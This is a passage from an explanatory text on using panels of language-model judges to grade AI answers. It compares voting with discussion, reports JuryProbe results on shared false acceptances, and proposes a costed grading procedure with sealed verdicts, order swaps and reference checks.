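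On one set of 80 questions, Li and colleagues also report that GPT-4 agreed with people on 35.0 per cent of comparisons, GPT-4 and Claude on 36.8 per cent after discussion, and a larger group of judges on 43.8 per cent by voting without discussion. Giving better judges more weight raised this to 46.3 per cent. The comparison between voting and discussion isn't fair because the vote used more judges, but it shows why a single judge is too weak a baseline. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that ChatEval's discussions improved correlation with human judgments by roughly 10 to 16 per cent, but that gain is also measured against single-judge prompting.

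Voting can also do worse than discussion. In Xu, Hooi and Qiao's groups, the two copies of the weaker model would usually have outvoted the stronger model, but after discussion they often adopted its answer. Discussion seems most promising when the participants start with different mistakes, at least one has information the others lack, and they have clear criteria for recognising it. Copies of one model with a generic prompt don't reliably meet any of these conditions.

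### Agreement that needs checking

Sending only disputed verdicts to a check leaves out the mistakes that all the judges share. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measure how common these are. Three judges (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B) accept or reject factual claims without looking anything up. On a labelled sample of false claims, the method compares how often all three accept the same one with how often they would if their errors were independent:

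$$L = \frac{\text{observed rate of unanimous false acceptance}}{p_1\,p_2\,p_3}$$

where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the rates at which each judge accepts false claims. If each accepts 30 per cent, they should all accept the same one 2.7 per cent of the time. A real rate of 12 per cent would give an $L$ of about 4.4.

JuryProbe flags a panel as risky if $L$ is above 1.5, the correlation between false acceptances is above 0.15 and the excess is statistically significant. The same judges then re-examine every claim that a majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference. Rejected claims stay rejected. The table shows the results for claims in which the experimenters changed a number. Each test used 150 true and 150 false claims.

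| Method | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Judge calls with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no references | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Check disagreements only | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Check every majority acceptance (JuryProbe) | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking disagreements corrected none of the unanimous mistakes. JuryProbe removed those mistakes but never restored a true claim that the majority had rejected. The figures imply that checking both disagreements and unanimous acceptances would accept 76.2 per cent of true claims and no false ones, with about 630 calls.

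The references were ideal because they directly contradicted the altered claims. In a test on scientific claims using evidence from a simple search program, false acceptances fell from 21.1 to 2.1 per cent, but true acceptances also fell, from 59.5 to 32.6 per cent. A panel of larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B, was risky in every test on these claims. JuryProbe consistently passed a panel only on an artificial set of self-contradictory claims, so a panel that passes is not necessarily safe. The labelled sample also needs updating when the kinds of error change.

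### A grading procedure

These results, and those on answer order and peer influence, suggest the following procedure. The costs are for three judges and one pair of answers.

| Step | Added cost | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge gives a sealed first verdict | 3 calls | In grading, with mixed results against the best single judge |
| Each judge also sees the answers in the other order | 3 calls | In grading, where it cancels a constant lean towards one position |
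| Disputed verdicts, and agreement from a risky panel, go to a check against facts | A reference or test run, plus any calls to apply it | On factual claims and, in a limited form, on code |
| If no check can settle a dispute, the judges exchange reasons once, with names hidden | 6 longer calls | Discussion in grading, with mixed results; hidden names only in question answering |
| The judges also answer again with no peers, and with votes but no reasons | 12 calls | As a research method, not as a way to decide which flips to accept |
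| The system logs every flip and its direction | Storage, plus labelled items to show which flips were right | As a measurement, not as a way to improve grades |

A developer must keep the judges' first verdicts, because discussion can erase the disagreements that show which answers need checking. If a judge picks a different answer when the order is swapped, it counts as undecided and the panel's verdict counts as disputed. Kohli's estimates of effective votes stabilised with 200 to 300 labelled items, so a developer can measure a panel without much labelling before adding judges to it. Groups of five judges in that study were worth 1.96 votes on average, and all nine together were worth 2.18.

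In the discussion, all the judges write at the same time and read one another's reasons in shuffled order, so none of them goes first. Scores can stay visible because hiding them made grades worse on average in Song and colleagues' study. A meta-judge that reads the judges' independent verdicts would need fewer model calls than a discussion, just one for each answer order, but there is only weak evidence that it improves on a good single judge.

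An undisputed pair takes 6 calls, and a disputed pair that goes through discussion and both controls takes 24. If a quarter of all pairs are disputed, the average is 10.5 calls per pair when every disputed pair gets the controls, and 7.8 when only one in ten does. Running the controls on a sample is enough to estimate how often the judges capitulate, but not to identify which flips were capitulations.

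The hardest decision is when a discussion should overturn the sealed vote. A cautious rule would require a reason that someone can check against the answer, such as a missing fact or a faulty step. Nobody has tested this rule in grading, and when Hao and colleagues gave models a similar instruction, it blocked good corrections as well as bad ones. No experiment described here has tested the whole procedure. A fair test would compare the discussion with extra separate verdicts that use the same number of tokens, judging both against human grades. If the extra verdicts do as well, the developer can leave out the discussion.
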